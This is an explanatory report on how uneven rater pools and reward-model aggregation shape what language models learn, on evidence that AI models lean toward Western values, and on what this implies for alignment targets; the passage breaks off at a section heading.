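Raters may also give different answers depending on whether they speak for themselves or for their culture. *Whose Norms?* (2026) presented 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States with conflicts between a cultural custom and someone's personal preference. For each conflict, participants chose whether to follow the custom or allow the preference, once based on their own judgment and once based on what they saw as their culture's norm. The researchers could then measure the gap between the two answers.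 With an average of 40 people per country, the study is better suited to measuring this gap across the whole sample than to ranking countries.

The difference between what raters prefer and what they think is right for their country matters to any developer that hires people to represent a country. An Indian rater might think that guests should remove their shoes at the door but not mind if her own guests keep them on. She would choose the answer that insists on the custom if asked which is right for India, but she might choose the other if asked which she prefers.

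## How does an uneven pool of raters change what a model learns?

An uneven pool of raters can teach a model to prefer an answer that most of its users would reject. This can happen because a standard reward model gives each answer a single score, which can't show that one group likes the answer and another dislikes it. Developers can correct the balance by giving some raters more weight, but the model will then follow a different majority. Other remedies do more for the groups that lose out, though most need more information about raters. Their gains have so far been small when tested on real people's choices.

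### One score for everyone

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns wins and losses into scores. If the gap is answer A's score minus answer B's, then:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 means raters choose A half the time, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. With only two answers, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's share of the choices to B's.

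In an invented example, 70% of group X and 10% of group Y prefer A. Group X supplies 80% of the raters but makes up 30% of the population the developer wants to serve.

| Whose choices count | Share from X | Prefer A | Gap | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The raters as recruited | 80% | 56 + 2 = 58% | +0.32 | A |
| The intended population | 30% | 21 + 7 = 28% | −0.94 | B |

The ranking reverses, and A ranks higher only when X supplies more than two-thirds of the choices. Neither gap describes both groups, because X alone would produce a gap of +0.85 and Y alone would produce −2.20. A gap of +0.32 implies that every rater has a 58% chance of preferring A, which is a little too low for X and far too high for Y.

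Later training can turn this small lead into nearly uniform behaviour. Developers reward the language model for high-scoring answers but penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. If the original model gave A and B equally often, the trained model's odds of giving A are e^(gap / penalty). With a penalty of 1 and a gap of +0.32, it gives A 58% of the time, which matches A's share among the raters. With a penalty of 0.1, it gives A 96% of the time. If the developer had weighted the raters to match the population, a model trained with the 0.1 penalty would almost never give A.

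*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a single reward model learns from two groups with conflicting preferences. The study used GPT-4 to simulate the raters and varied how many came from each group. The table shows the percentage of each group's choices that the reward model predicted correctly. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Majority to minority | Majority's choices | Minority's choices |
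|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

Most of the minority's loss occurred between the first two rows. A developer with ten majority raters for every minority rater would therefore have gained little by recruiting enough minority raters to lower the ratio to six to one.

Real raters from different countries seldom disagree this consistently, but a single reward model still predicts their choices poorly. In *PEBS* (2026), a reward model trained on the pooled choices of PRISM's international participants correctly predicted 64% of the choices of people outside its training data. A model with about one-fourteenth as many parameters did only about three percentage points worse, so increasing model size alone seems unlikely to make the predictions accurate.

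### Borda counts and strongly held views

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that Bradley-Terry training makes a reward model rank answers by their Borda count, a score from an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers. With more than two answers, this ranking can differ from the majority's preference. The proof assumes unlimited data, raters who compare every pair equally often, and a model that can give any answer any score.

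Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank a frank answer first, a balanced one second and a cautious one third. The other 40 rank the balanced answer first, the cautious one second and the frank one third.

| Answer | Beats frank | Beats balanced | Beats cautious | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Balanced | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Cautious | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The balanced answer gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer the frank one. Here the rule keeps the minority's least favourite answer from winning. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a general tendency of Borda counts to favour consensus answers and smooth over sharp disagreement.

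But the result depends on which answers the raters see. Without the cautious answer, which nobody ranks first, the frank one would win. Raters can also manipulate the result. If the 60 who like frankness pretended to prefer the cautious answer to the balanced one, the balanced answer's average would fall to 40% and the frank one would win.

These problems are not inevitable. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites research showing that training can follow majorities when a single person judges each pair, and that developers can restore majority rule by reweighting the comparisons.

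Neither Borda counts nor majority rule properly reflects how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college applications. It can mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families, or use the space for something else. Most raters come from richer families and find the grant information slightly annoying, but poorer students may need it to afford college.

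Suppose 80% of students are richer, and an answer that mentions the grant is worth 4 points to them, while one that leaves it out is worth 5. For the other 20%, mentioning the grant is worth 10 points and leaving it out is worth 0. On average, mentioning it is worth 5.2 points (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10) and leaving it out is worth 4. Yet 80% of raters vote to leave it out, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher.

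Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count is its average position in each rater's own ranking. Moving from second place to first therefore counts the same however much the difference matters to the rater. The researchers acknowledge that ignoring intensity can be useful, because giving more weight to intense preferences would give fanatics more influence.

People choose less consistently when they barely care, so their choices give the model some information about how strongly they feel. If every student in the example followed the Bradley-Terry formula individually, the richer ones would choose the answer without the grant only 73% of the time, and the poorer ones would almost never choose it. That answer would still win 58% of all comparisons.

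Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average satisfaction such training can lose. They describe the standard reward model as fitting a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. If people pick an answer that is perfect for them over a useless one 99% of the time, and each person makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee more than about 43% of the average satisfaction a developer could achieve by knowing exactly what everyone wanted.

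Standard RLHF can do much worse than this limit in some of their cases. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse a version that limits how extreme the scores can be. They are more favourable, calling RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". Both analyses concern average satisfaction, so even a good result would not guarantee that a model serves every group well.

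Developers can train a better model if they know more about their raters. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, conclude that the best single model would maximise the average reward across types of user. Finding that average requires information about who made each choice, though even a little information helps.

### Weighting and quotas

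Weighting is the cheapest way to correct a pool's balance because it needs no new raters. In the example with groups X and Y, suppose the pool has 1,000 raters. Each of the 800 from X gets a weight of 0.375 (30% divided by 80%), and each of the 200 from Y gets 3.5 (70% divided by 20%). The weighted pool then matches the population's split of 30% X and 70% Y.

The cost is precision, since a few people now decide most of the result. Survey researchers estimate it with the effective sample size:

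effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Here, that is 1,000² / 2,562.5, or about 390. The 1,000 weighted raters are about as informative as 390 raters recruited in the right proportions, assuming answers vary equally within both groups. The margin of error on a figure near 50% grows from about 3 percentage points to about 5. If only 20 of the 1,000 raters came from Y, the effective sample size would be about 41, and those 20 people would determine 70% of the result.

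Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) ranked 28 chatbots in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They asked 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare chatbots in conversation, then weighted the results to match census data. All three work for Prolific, which recruits people for such studies and so benefits if developers believe the choice of raters matters.

Age affected the ranking more than ethnicity or politics did. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British people aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. A developer who weighted a young pool of raters by nationality alone would not correct for this difference.

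Recruiting by quota avoids the loss of precision. If the developer hired 300 raters from X and 700 from Y, all 1,000 would count equally. But quotas cost more, and they balance only the characteristics the developer chooses. Zhang and colleagues, for example, balanced a subset of 2,215 raters on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education or region.

Even a balanced pool produces only one score per answer. Weighting the raters in the example makes B win, which suits the 90% of Y who prefer it, but 70% of X now get the answer they like less.

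### Separate and personal reward models

Developers can avoid choosing between the groups by training a reward model for each. *PAFO* (2026) treats a model trained on everyone's choices as the majority's model, then trains a copy of it on each minority's choices. The minorities still benefit from what the first model learned about good answers in general.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. It compares each country's PRISM choices with the predictions of a general reward model. The method concentrates on choices where the two disagree, but gives less weight to the strongest disagreements, which might be errors or extreme views. The paper tests the method on two general models. The table gives the average share of choices predicted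 correctly across the seven countries, using the best version of the method for each model.

| | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| After ordinary training on the country's choices | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| After training with the new method | 63.4% | 63.0% |

Oh and colleagues' method beat ordinary training by an average of 1.3 points with the OpenAssistant model and by less than 0.2 points with the stronger Tülu model. The gain of "up to 7 points" that they report comes from Mexico with OpenAssistant. The country-specific models also remained poor at predicting each country's distinctive preferences. Where a country's raters disagreed with the general OpenAssistant model, the best version was right only 29% of the time. Training only on those disagreements raised this to 63%, but the model then correctly predicted fewer than half of the country's choices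 overall.

Separate models also need enough raters from each country. Oh and colleagues left out countries with 20 participants or fewer. All their training data were in English, so their Mexican model may not suit people who use a chatbot in Spanish.

Personalised reward models share data more efficiently. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a design that learns a few scoring rules from everyone and a different mix of them for each rater:

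rater's score for an answer = (weight 1 × rule 1) + (weight 2 × rule 2) + …

One rule might favour short answers and another warm ones, though learned rules may not be so easy to interpret. Fitting the model to a new person then requires only enough of their choices to estimate how much weight they give each rule, and nobody has to assume that all Indians or all Canadians want the same thing.

Such designs work best when developers record which choices came from the same person. If 58% of anonymous choices favour A, everyone might lean slightly towards it, or 58% of people might always choose it and the rest might never choose it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons between two answers can't reveal these hidden types of rater, and that developers need rankings of at least three answers to find them.

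Adapting a model to individuals can make it worse in other ways. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) tested this on three datasets. On two of them, reward models became better at predicting individual preferences but clearly worse at judging safety and reasoning, a loss the researchers call the "personalization tax". On the third, where preferences differed less, little changed. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that personal reward models need private information and can amplify a user's more extreme preferences. It suggests combining these models with a safety model that all users share.

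Larger general models don't necessarily judge individual tastes better. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), an InternLM2 reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the answer that suited a particular user in 66% to 75% of cases, depending on the topic. The version with 20 billion parameters scored lower on all three topics.

### Allowing for disagreement in one model

A developer may still want one model for everyone, perhaps because it does not know who its users are. It can at least train the reward model to recognise answers that divide people. Siththaranjan and colleagues replaced the single score with a range of possible scores. In one version, each answer has an average *m* and a spread *s*, and the chance that A beats B depends on both:

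chance that A beats B = Φ((*m*A − *m*B) / √(*s*A² + *s*B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve. An answer that every rater finds mediocre can have the same average rating as one that half of them love and half hate, but the second answer's ratings will be more spread out.

The researchers tested this on Anthropic's early data, in which some raters had been asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They didn't tell the model which instruction applied to each choice, but the method still detected that raters were using different standards. Differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from the helpfulness data alone and 77% when it learned from the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% when it learned from both.

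The researchers then judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, so that an answer with a wide spread scored badly. In one version, the reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one in 13% of cases, compared with 25% for a standard model. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only two points lower. This caution suits dangerous requests, but a religious answer that comforts many people and irritates others would also score badly, so a model trained this way might become bland.

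Keeping raters' disagreements in the training data can help, even without a new kind of reward model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compared training on every rating with training on the majority's verdict. Training on every rating reduced toxic language by about 53% more. Training only on cases where everyone agreed reduced it the least, probably in part because it discarded so much data. The comparison doesn't show whether minority raters were happier with the result.

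Developers can also try to protect whichever group the model serves worst. Chakraborty and colleagues first group raters by assigning each one to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retraining each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeating the process. They then train the language model in steps, each time improving it for the group with the lowest expected score.

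In one test, the new model's answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A model trained with a single reward model and a ten-to-one pool did so 55% of the time for the majority and 45% for the minority. The test had only 50 questions, so chance could explain part of the difference, but two other pairs of groups showed the same pattern. GPT-4 simulated the raters and judged the answers. The researchers also knew in advance that there were two groups, and finding groups among real people would be harder.

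Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, tested a related method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Their method gives a country more weight during training when the model does badly on that country's answers. It improved results for the country where the model did worst and narrowed the gap between countries.

The model initially did worse on two countries than on the others. If Ramesh and colleagues numbered the countries in the order they listed them, those two were Egypt and Japan, which had more data than India or China. Giving less weight to countries with more data would then have reduced the influence of Egypt and Japan. The researchers also treated each country's most popular answer as the correct one, so their method did not protect people who disagreed with most of their compatriots.

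The example with groups X and Y shows the drawbacks these approaches can have. The table gives the share of people who would get the answer they prefer if X made up 30% of the population. The table also includes serving groups in proportion to their size, an idea that *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) develops.

| Approach | Answers given | Group X | Group Y | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted raters | Always A | 70% | 10% | 28% |
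| Weighted raters | Always B | 30% | 90% | 72% |
| In proportion to group size | A 30% of the time, B 70% | 42% | 66% | 59% |
| Protecting the worst-served group | A and B equally often | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Separate models | A for X, B for Y | 70% | 90% | 84% |

Protecting the worst-served group raises the share of X who get what they want from 30% to 50%, but lowers the share of all people who do from 72% to 50%. It would protect X in the same way if X were only 1% of the population. Ramesh and colleagues accept that their method can lower average performance and suggest a compromise between the average and the worst-served group.

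Separate models do best in the table, provided the developer knows who belongs to which group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that chatbots with user accounts already have custom instructions, settings and memories that could help them tailor their answers to different people. It studies how to protect many overlapping groups at once, because a guarantee about average satisfaction does not extend to each group.

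### What weighting can't repair

Reweighting raters cannot recover a preference for an answer they never saw. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge play a rater who always chose the answer closest to one value, such as tradition, and then trained models on the judge's choices. When the answers came from 21 models in the usual way, training barely increased how much the models expressed that value. When a single model generated four deliberately varied answers, the trained models beat the originals at expressing it about 70% to 90% of the time. Even a pool made up entirely of traditional raters would therefore have little effect if all the answers were secular.

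Petrova and colleagues' results suggest that raters often see little difference between chatbots on questions of values. When asked which chatbot was better on trust, ethics and safety, raters called a tie in 65% of their answers, compared with 10% when asked for an overall winner. Most of the conversations may not have raised an ethical question.

Weighting also cannot correct for groups that the developer never sampled, since zero raters multiplied by any weight is still zero. If a group is represented by a few unusual members, the estimate can be almost as misleading. Suppose that all the raters from Y are English-speaking graduates, and 40% of them prefer A, compared with 10% of Y as a whole. Even with correct weights, the developer would estimate that 49% of the population prefers A (0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40), when the true figure is 28%.

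Someone also still has to choose the target population. In the example, if X makes up 80% of the product's users but 30% of the world's adults, the majority of users would choose A and the majority of adults worldwide would choose B. Developers who leave the ratings unweighted are treating the people they happened to recruit as the population the model should serve.

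## Do AI models carry one region's values into others?

On average, AI models answer questions about values more like people in Western countries than like people in Africa, the Middle East or China. Researchers have found this tilt in models made in China as well as in the United States. The training that turns a model into a chatbot seems to strengthen the tilt, but Western raters are only one possible reason. Measurements of any single model are much less reliable, because rewording a question can change the model's answer by as much as the difference between two countries' answers.

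### Comparing a model with a country

The standard test puts survey questions to a model and compares its answers with those of people in each country. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, used 2,556 multiple-choice questions from Pew and the World Values Survey, a collection they called GlobalOpinionQA. For each question, they compared the probability that the model gave to each option with the share of a country's respondents who chose it. If *p* is the model's probability for an option, *q* is the country's share and *m* is the average of the two, then:

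distance = √(½ Σ *p* log₂(*p* / *m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q* / *m*))

similarity = 1 − distance

Σ means adding up the results for all the options. This measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0 if the two sets of percentages are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Durmus and colleagues then averaged the similarity over all the questions.

One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. The table shows the formula applied to the published shares of people who chose a strong economy in three countries, assuming that everyone else chose democracy.

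| Country | Chose a strong economy | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 41% | 0.55 |
| Turkey | 49% | 0.49 |
| Russia | 83% | 0.22 |

The model was closest to the United States, but Americans were still about 30 times as likely as the model to choose the economy. A ranking of countries by similarity can't show whether the model closely resembles any of them.

Across all the questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Anthropic had trained it mainly on feedback from North Americans. The company had also used written principles, some of which encouraged perspectives from outside the United States, but the answers still leaned toward this group of countries.

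Naming a country in the question moved the model's answers towards those of people in that country, sometimes much too far. About 31% of Russians, and a similar share of Americans, considered sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how a Russian would reply.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) placed five OpenAI models on a map of 107 countries and territories. Answers to ten survey questions determine each position. The axes are the two main contrasts in the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from security to self-expression, which includes tolerance of diversity. The straight-line distance between a model and a country measures how much their answers differ.

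GPT-4o's answers were closest to Finland's (a distance of 0.20) and farthest from Jordan's (4.10). When the researchers told it to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country, its average distance from that country fell from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, but the distance from Finland rose to 2.43, and for 29% of countries the instruction didn't help or made the match worse. Its answers for Finland may have reflected a general idea of what Finns are like. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compares models' answers with the European Social Survey and argues that reliance on such general ideas is more widespread.

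### Pretraining or later training?

A model could come to favor one region's values in pretraining, when it learns to predict text from the internet, much of it in English. This could also happen in post-training, when developers use example answers, preference data and other methods to turn the model into an assistant. Testing the same model before and after post-training helps separate the effects of the two stages.

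Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared four chatbots' answers to 245 questions with the answers of people in seven countries. The table shows the results for Meta's Llama 2. A positive number means the model's answers were closer to those of Americans than to those of people in the other country.

| Compared with | Before post-training | After post-training |
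|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| China | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | 3.5 points |

The other three chatbots showed similar trends. Their similarity to Germans and Australians hardly changed relative to their similarity to Americans. Post-training therefore seems to have added a few points to the tilt, but the raters' nationality can't be the whole explanation, because only Llama 2's chatbot learned from human preferences. The other three learned from GPT-4's preferences, which human raters had only partly shaped.

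Before post-training, all the models were closer to Nigerians than to Americans, though the internet surely contains more American text than Nigerian. A model that hasn't yet learned to answer multiple-choice questions may spread its probabilities widely, which would make it resemble whichever public is most divided. Some of the later shift may therefore have come from the models concentrating their probabilities on fewer answers rather than becoming more American.

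Ryan and colleagues also tested the reward model behind one of the chatbots, Starling, on 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. Its ranking of countries closely matched that of Americans in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93). But the chatbot trained with it still ranked countries much as the model it was built from did. The researchers suggest that a reward model has little influence on a chatbot's answers about subjects that don't come up in training. Durmus and colleagues had likewise been surprised to find that the amount of RLHF had no strong effect on whose opinions their model resembled.

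More recent work suggests that much of the narrowing happens before developers use any preference data. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) followed Meta's Llama 3.1 through the stages that turned it into a chatbot called Tulu 3. At each stage, the model predicted how people in 12 countries had answered the World Values Survey, given a short description of each person. Before post-training, its predictions were 1.22 times as spread out as the real answers. This ratio fell to 0.59 after training on example responses, then rose slightly to 0.64 after preference training. Some of the original spread must have been error, since the predictions varied more than the real answers did, but accuracy rose by less than one percentage point as the spread halved.

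Training the chatbot on survey answers made its predictions more accurate but even less varied, especially outside the West. The most accurate version reproduced 70% to 87% of the real variation in answers for WEIRD countries but only 11% for Nigeria, where it predicted nearly the same answers for everyone.

Controlled experiments give stronger evidence that post-training can tilt a model toward one group's values. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey answers that mixed the majority views of two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in known proportions. On subjects covered in training, the models' answers favoured the better-represented group more than the training data did. This exaggeration was smaller when the models reasoned before answering.

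The researchers also tried to undo the tilt. Further training on balanced example answers brought a model back to the middle, but training on balanced preference data left it close to where it had started. A developer that recruits more non-Western raters late in the process may need them to outnumber the Western ones to cancel an existing tilt. Because these experiments used fairly small models and only American groups, they show what can happen but don't explain how any particular product became Western.

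Post-training doesn't push every model in the same direction, either. *Whose Norms?* compared models before and after post-training and found that Llama became more likely to put personal preferences ahead of cultural customs, while DeepSeek and Mistral became less likely to.

### Newer models and other languages

Models available in 2026 still had the tilt. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini ten personal dilemmas, set in ten countries, and scored 840 answers against the World Values Survey. All three models' advice was more individualistic than the local public's values. The gap averaged 0.76 on the study's scale and was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85. The tilt was stronger in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles but reversed in those about authority at work.

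Japan was the only country for which the models were too collectivist. The study attributes this to traditional stereotypes of Japan that no longer match what Japanese people say in surveys. A model can therefore make a country seem too different from the West as well as too similar.

More often, models make countries seem too alike. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of nearly every scale. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) asked models to predict how appropriate people in various societies would find everyday behaviour. Every model predicted smaller differences between societies than surveys had measured. The researchers also tried prompting in local languages for 16 societies, but this did not solve the problem.

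Language can still change a model's answers. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave GPT the same psychological tests in Chinese and English for *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*. Its answers put more weight on relationships with others and on context in Chinese, and were more independent and analytic in English. According to MIT Sloan, where Lu teaches, ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, showed the same pattern. *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025) disputes that these differences are robust.

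A model's answers can move towards Chinese values without matching those of Chinese people. Lu and colleagues compared a model's answers in one language with its answers in another, whereas Durmus and colleagues compared a model's answers with those of real populations. When Durmus and colleagues asked their questions in Russian, the model's answers remained closer to those of Americans and Canadians than to those of Russians. The effect of language also varies between models. In the 2026 test of personal dilemmas, using the local language made Claude more collectivist and Gemini more individualist, and made no difference to GPT-5.4.

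### Models built in China

A model's values can differ from those of the public in its developer's country. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The models answered a questionnaire about moral principles and 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce can be justified. All 20 answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

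The researchers measured similarity on a scale where 1 means a model and a person rank everything the same way and 0 means their answers are unrelated. On the 19 questions, the models were about 0.30 more similar to Americans than to Chinese people, even though the researchers compared each group with answers in its own language. The gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Telling a model it was Chinese or American made it only about 0.04 more similar to people of that nationality.

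A few subjects account for much of the gap on these questions. The models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents, and less accepting of corporal punishment. On the moral questionnaire, even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, so being "closer to Americans" partly reflects how varied Chinese opinion is. But every model was closer to Americans by a much larger margin than these averages were.

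Chinese models are more distinctive on politics. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. American models prompted in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models prompted in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

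These findings are compatible, because a developer can make a model follow an official line on activists without changing its answers about divorce. Buyl and colleagues compared models with each other, not with the public, so their results don't show that Chinese models share the political opinions of Chinese people. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) did compare models with the public, and found that DeepSeek's models were not significantly better or worse than others, including American ones, at reproducing Chinese and American opinion.

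Haslett and colleagues can only guess why Chinese models resemble Americans, since companies don't publish their training data. One possible reason is that about half the text on the internet is in English. Chinese developers may also have trained their models on the outputs of American ones, which is known as distillation. Liu and colleagues' experiments show that distillation can transmit values. They gave one version of Llama a leaning towards one group's opinions, then trained smaller models on its outputs. The smaller models, one of them from the Chinese Qwen family, acquired the same leaning even though the training material contained no questions about opinions.

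### Are the scores only noise?

All these tests assume that a model has reasonably stable values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that this is often false. They gave five leading models 180 survey questions and changed only the order of the options, or whether the model had to reply with a number or with words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. A researcher could therefore reach different conclusions about a model's culture depending on whether they listed "very important" first or last.

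The problem also appears outside surveys. When models compared job applications written to express different cultural values, asking them to give reasons before rating significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

Instructions to represent a country worked badly too. Even when software searched for the best prompt, the models' answers were on average 1.94 times as far from people's answers as countries' answers were from each other. People in another country would have been a better guide to Nigerian opinion than a model told to answer as a Nigerian. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports more success with similar software, which moved an open OpenAI model closer to many countries on the cultural map, but not all. But a position on the map combines ten answers, so a model can be near a country while getting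 several of those answers wrong.

Earlier researchers forced GPT-4o to choose between saving people of different nationalities and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. Tests that give models trolley problems in several languages, such as those in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), could have the same weakness, because a model that must save either a man or a woman will appear to favour one of them, as players of the Moral Machine did.

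The map test's results are too unstable to support precise claims, such as that GPT-4o has Finnish values. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the test on 12 models, varying the wording and tone of the instructions. For 42% of model-question pairs, a model's answers varied more with wording and chance than the models differed from each other. A change of tone moved one model by 2.4 units, as far as GPT-4o was from the average country in Tao and colleagues' study. Two models could not be placed on the map because they refused to answer some questions on homosexuality, abortion or national pride.

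The evidence for the general tilt is stronger. With neutral instructions, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, including four from China, were in the self-expressive half of the map. If a coin toss decided each model's half, all ten would land there about once in a thousand tries. But the models are not independent, since several come from the same companies. All the questions were also in English, so a shared quirk could have pushed the models the same way. Still, Haslett and colleagues found a similar tilt with different questions in two languages, and the 2026 study of personal dilemmas found one in the advice models gave rather than in survey answers.

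"Self-expressive" is still a less specific description than "Western". One of the small Qwen models gave such secular answers that it was about 3.8 units from the average position of the GPT models, almost as far as GPT-4o was from Jordan.

Evidence that doesn't come from surveys also supports a Western tilt. *Silicon sampling* cites research in which Arabic models preferred Western names, foods and other cultural items to Arab ones, even in Arabic text. Khan and colleagues do not claim that cultural tests are worthless, but they recommend that researchers commit to a method before seeing the results and then try to disprove their own findings.

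### Effects on people's writing

A model can influence its users even if it has no stable values. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote about subjects connected with their culture, with and without suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions led Indians to write more like Americans, in both content and style. They also saved Americans more effort than they saved Indians.

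Khan and colleagues' objection hardly applies here, because the researchers measured what people wrote, not a model's stated values. But the experiment doesn't show whether the Indian participants' opinions changed, or whether they would write differently once the suggestions stopped. Someone may accept a suggested sentence because it is quicker than typing another.

### Knowledge, style and values

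Suppose a Nigerian woman asks a chatbot to help her write to her parents, who disapprove of the man she wants to marry. The chatbot might lack information about what her parents would find insulting. It might write a letter that sounds American. Or it might urge her to follow her own wishes when she would rather keep the peace. These are failures of knowledge, style and values, and a developer would have to fix each differently.

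When a model lacks knowledge of a culture, the remedy is more and better data. Ryan and colleagues tested models on transcripts of a word-guessing game played in English by Americans, Indians and Nigerians. Post-training on example answers raised one model's success rate by 29 percentage points for the American games, 20 for the Nigerian and 15 for the Indian. The model had learned much more about how Americans talk, but it had not become hostile to Indians. Fairly small additions of data can help. Another chatbot's reading comprehension improved in all nine languages tested, even though only 13% of the example answers used to train it were in languages other than English.

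Style may be easier to fix, because a developer doesn't have to decide what is right for Nigeria. The developer could base suggestions on the user's earlier writing, or offer fewer when people are writing about themselves.

Better knowledge won't necessarily change the advice a model gives. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of a cultural contrast, such as individualism over collectivism. The models increasingly took that side by default, even on subjects left out of the training. They also became worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer belonged to it. Training them only to recognise both sides restored much of their ability to take the other side when told to, but left their default answers largely unchanged. A chatbot retrained this way could help the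 Nigerian woman keep the peace with her parents, but only if she told it she wanted to.

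## What do these differences imply for what alignment should aim at?

The most defensible alignment target combines common limits on harm from AI with a good deal of local and personal variation in everything else. Cultural disagreement about AI does not rule out a common target, but the norms that societies share are not enough to define one, because they leave most of a chatbot's choices open. Where to set the common limits is largely a political question, and developers have so far involved the public in it only on a small scale.

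### From "cultures disagree" to "no common target"

It is tempting to conclude from the survey evidence that there is nothing AI should aim at everywhere. Written out in full, the argument needs five claims:

1. People in different cultures disagree about how AI should behave.
2. They disagree about values, not just about facts or circumstances.
3. They would still disagree if they were fully informed, impartial and thinking clearly.
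4. If they would still disagree, no answer is correct for everyone.
5. If no answer is correct for everyone, AI has no common target.

Surveys directly show only that people disagree, and some of that disagreement may not be about values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of people who take opposite sides on the death penalty because they have different beliefs about its effects. Two societies may also reach opposite views of polygamy by applying the same principle in different conditions. Similarly, people in countries with few doctors may disagree with people in countries with many about AI doctors, even though both groups want patients to get the best care available.

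### Would the disagreement survive full information?

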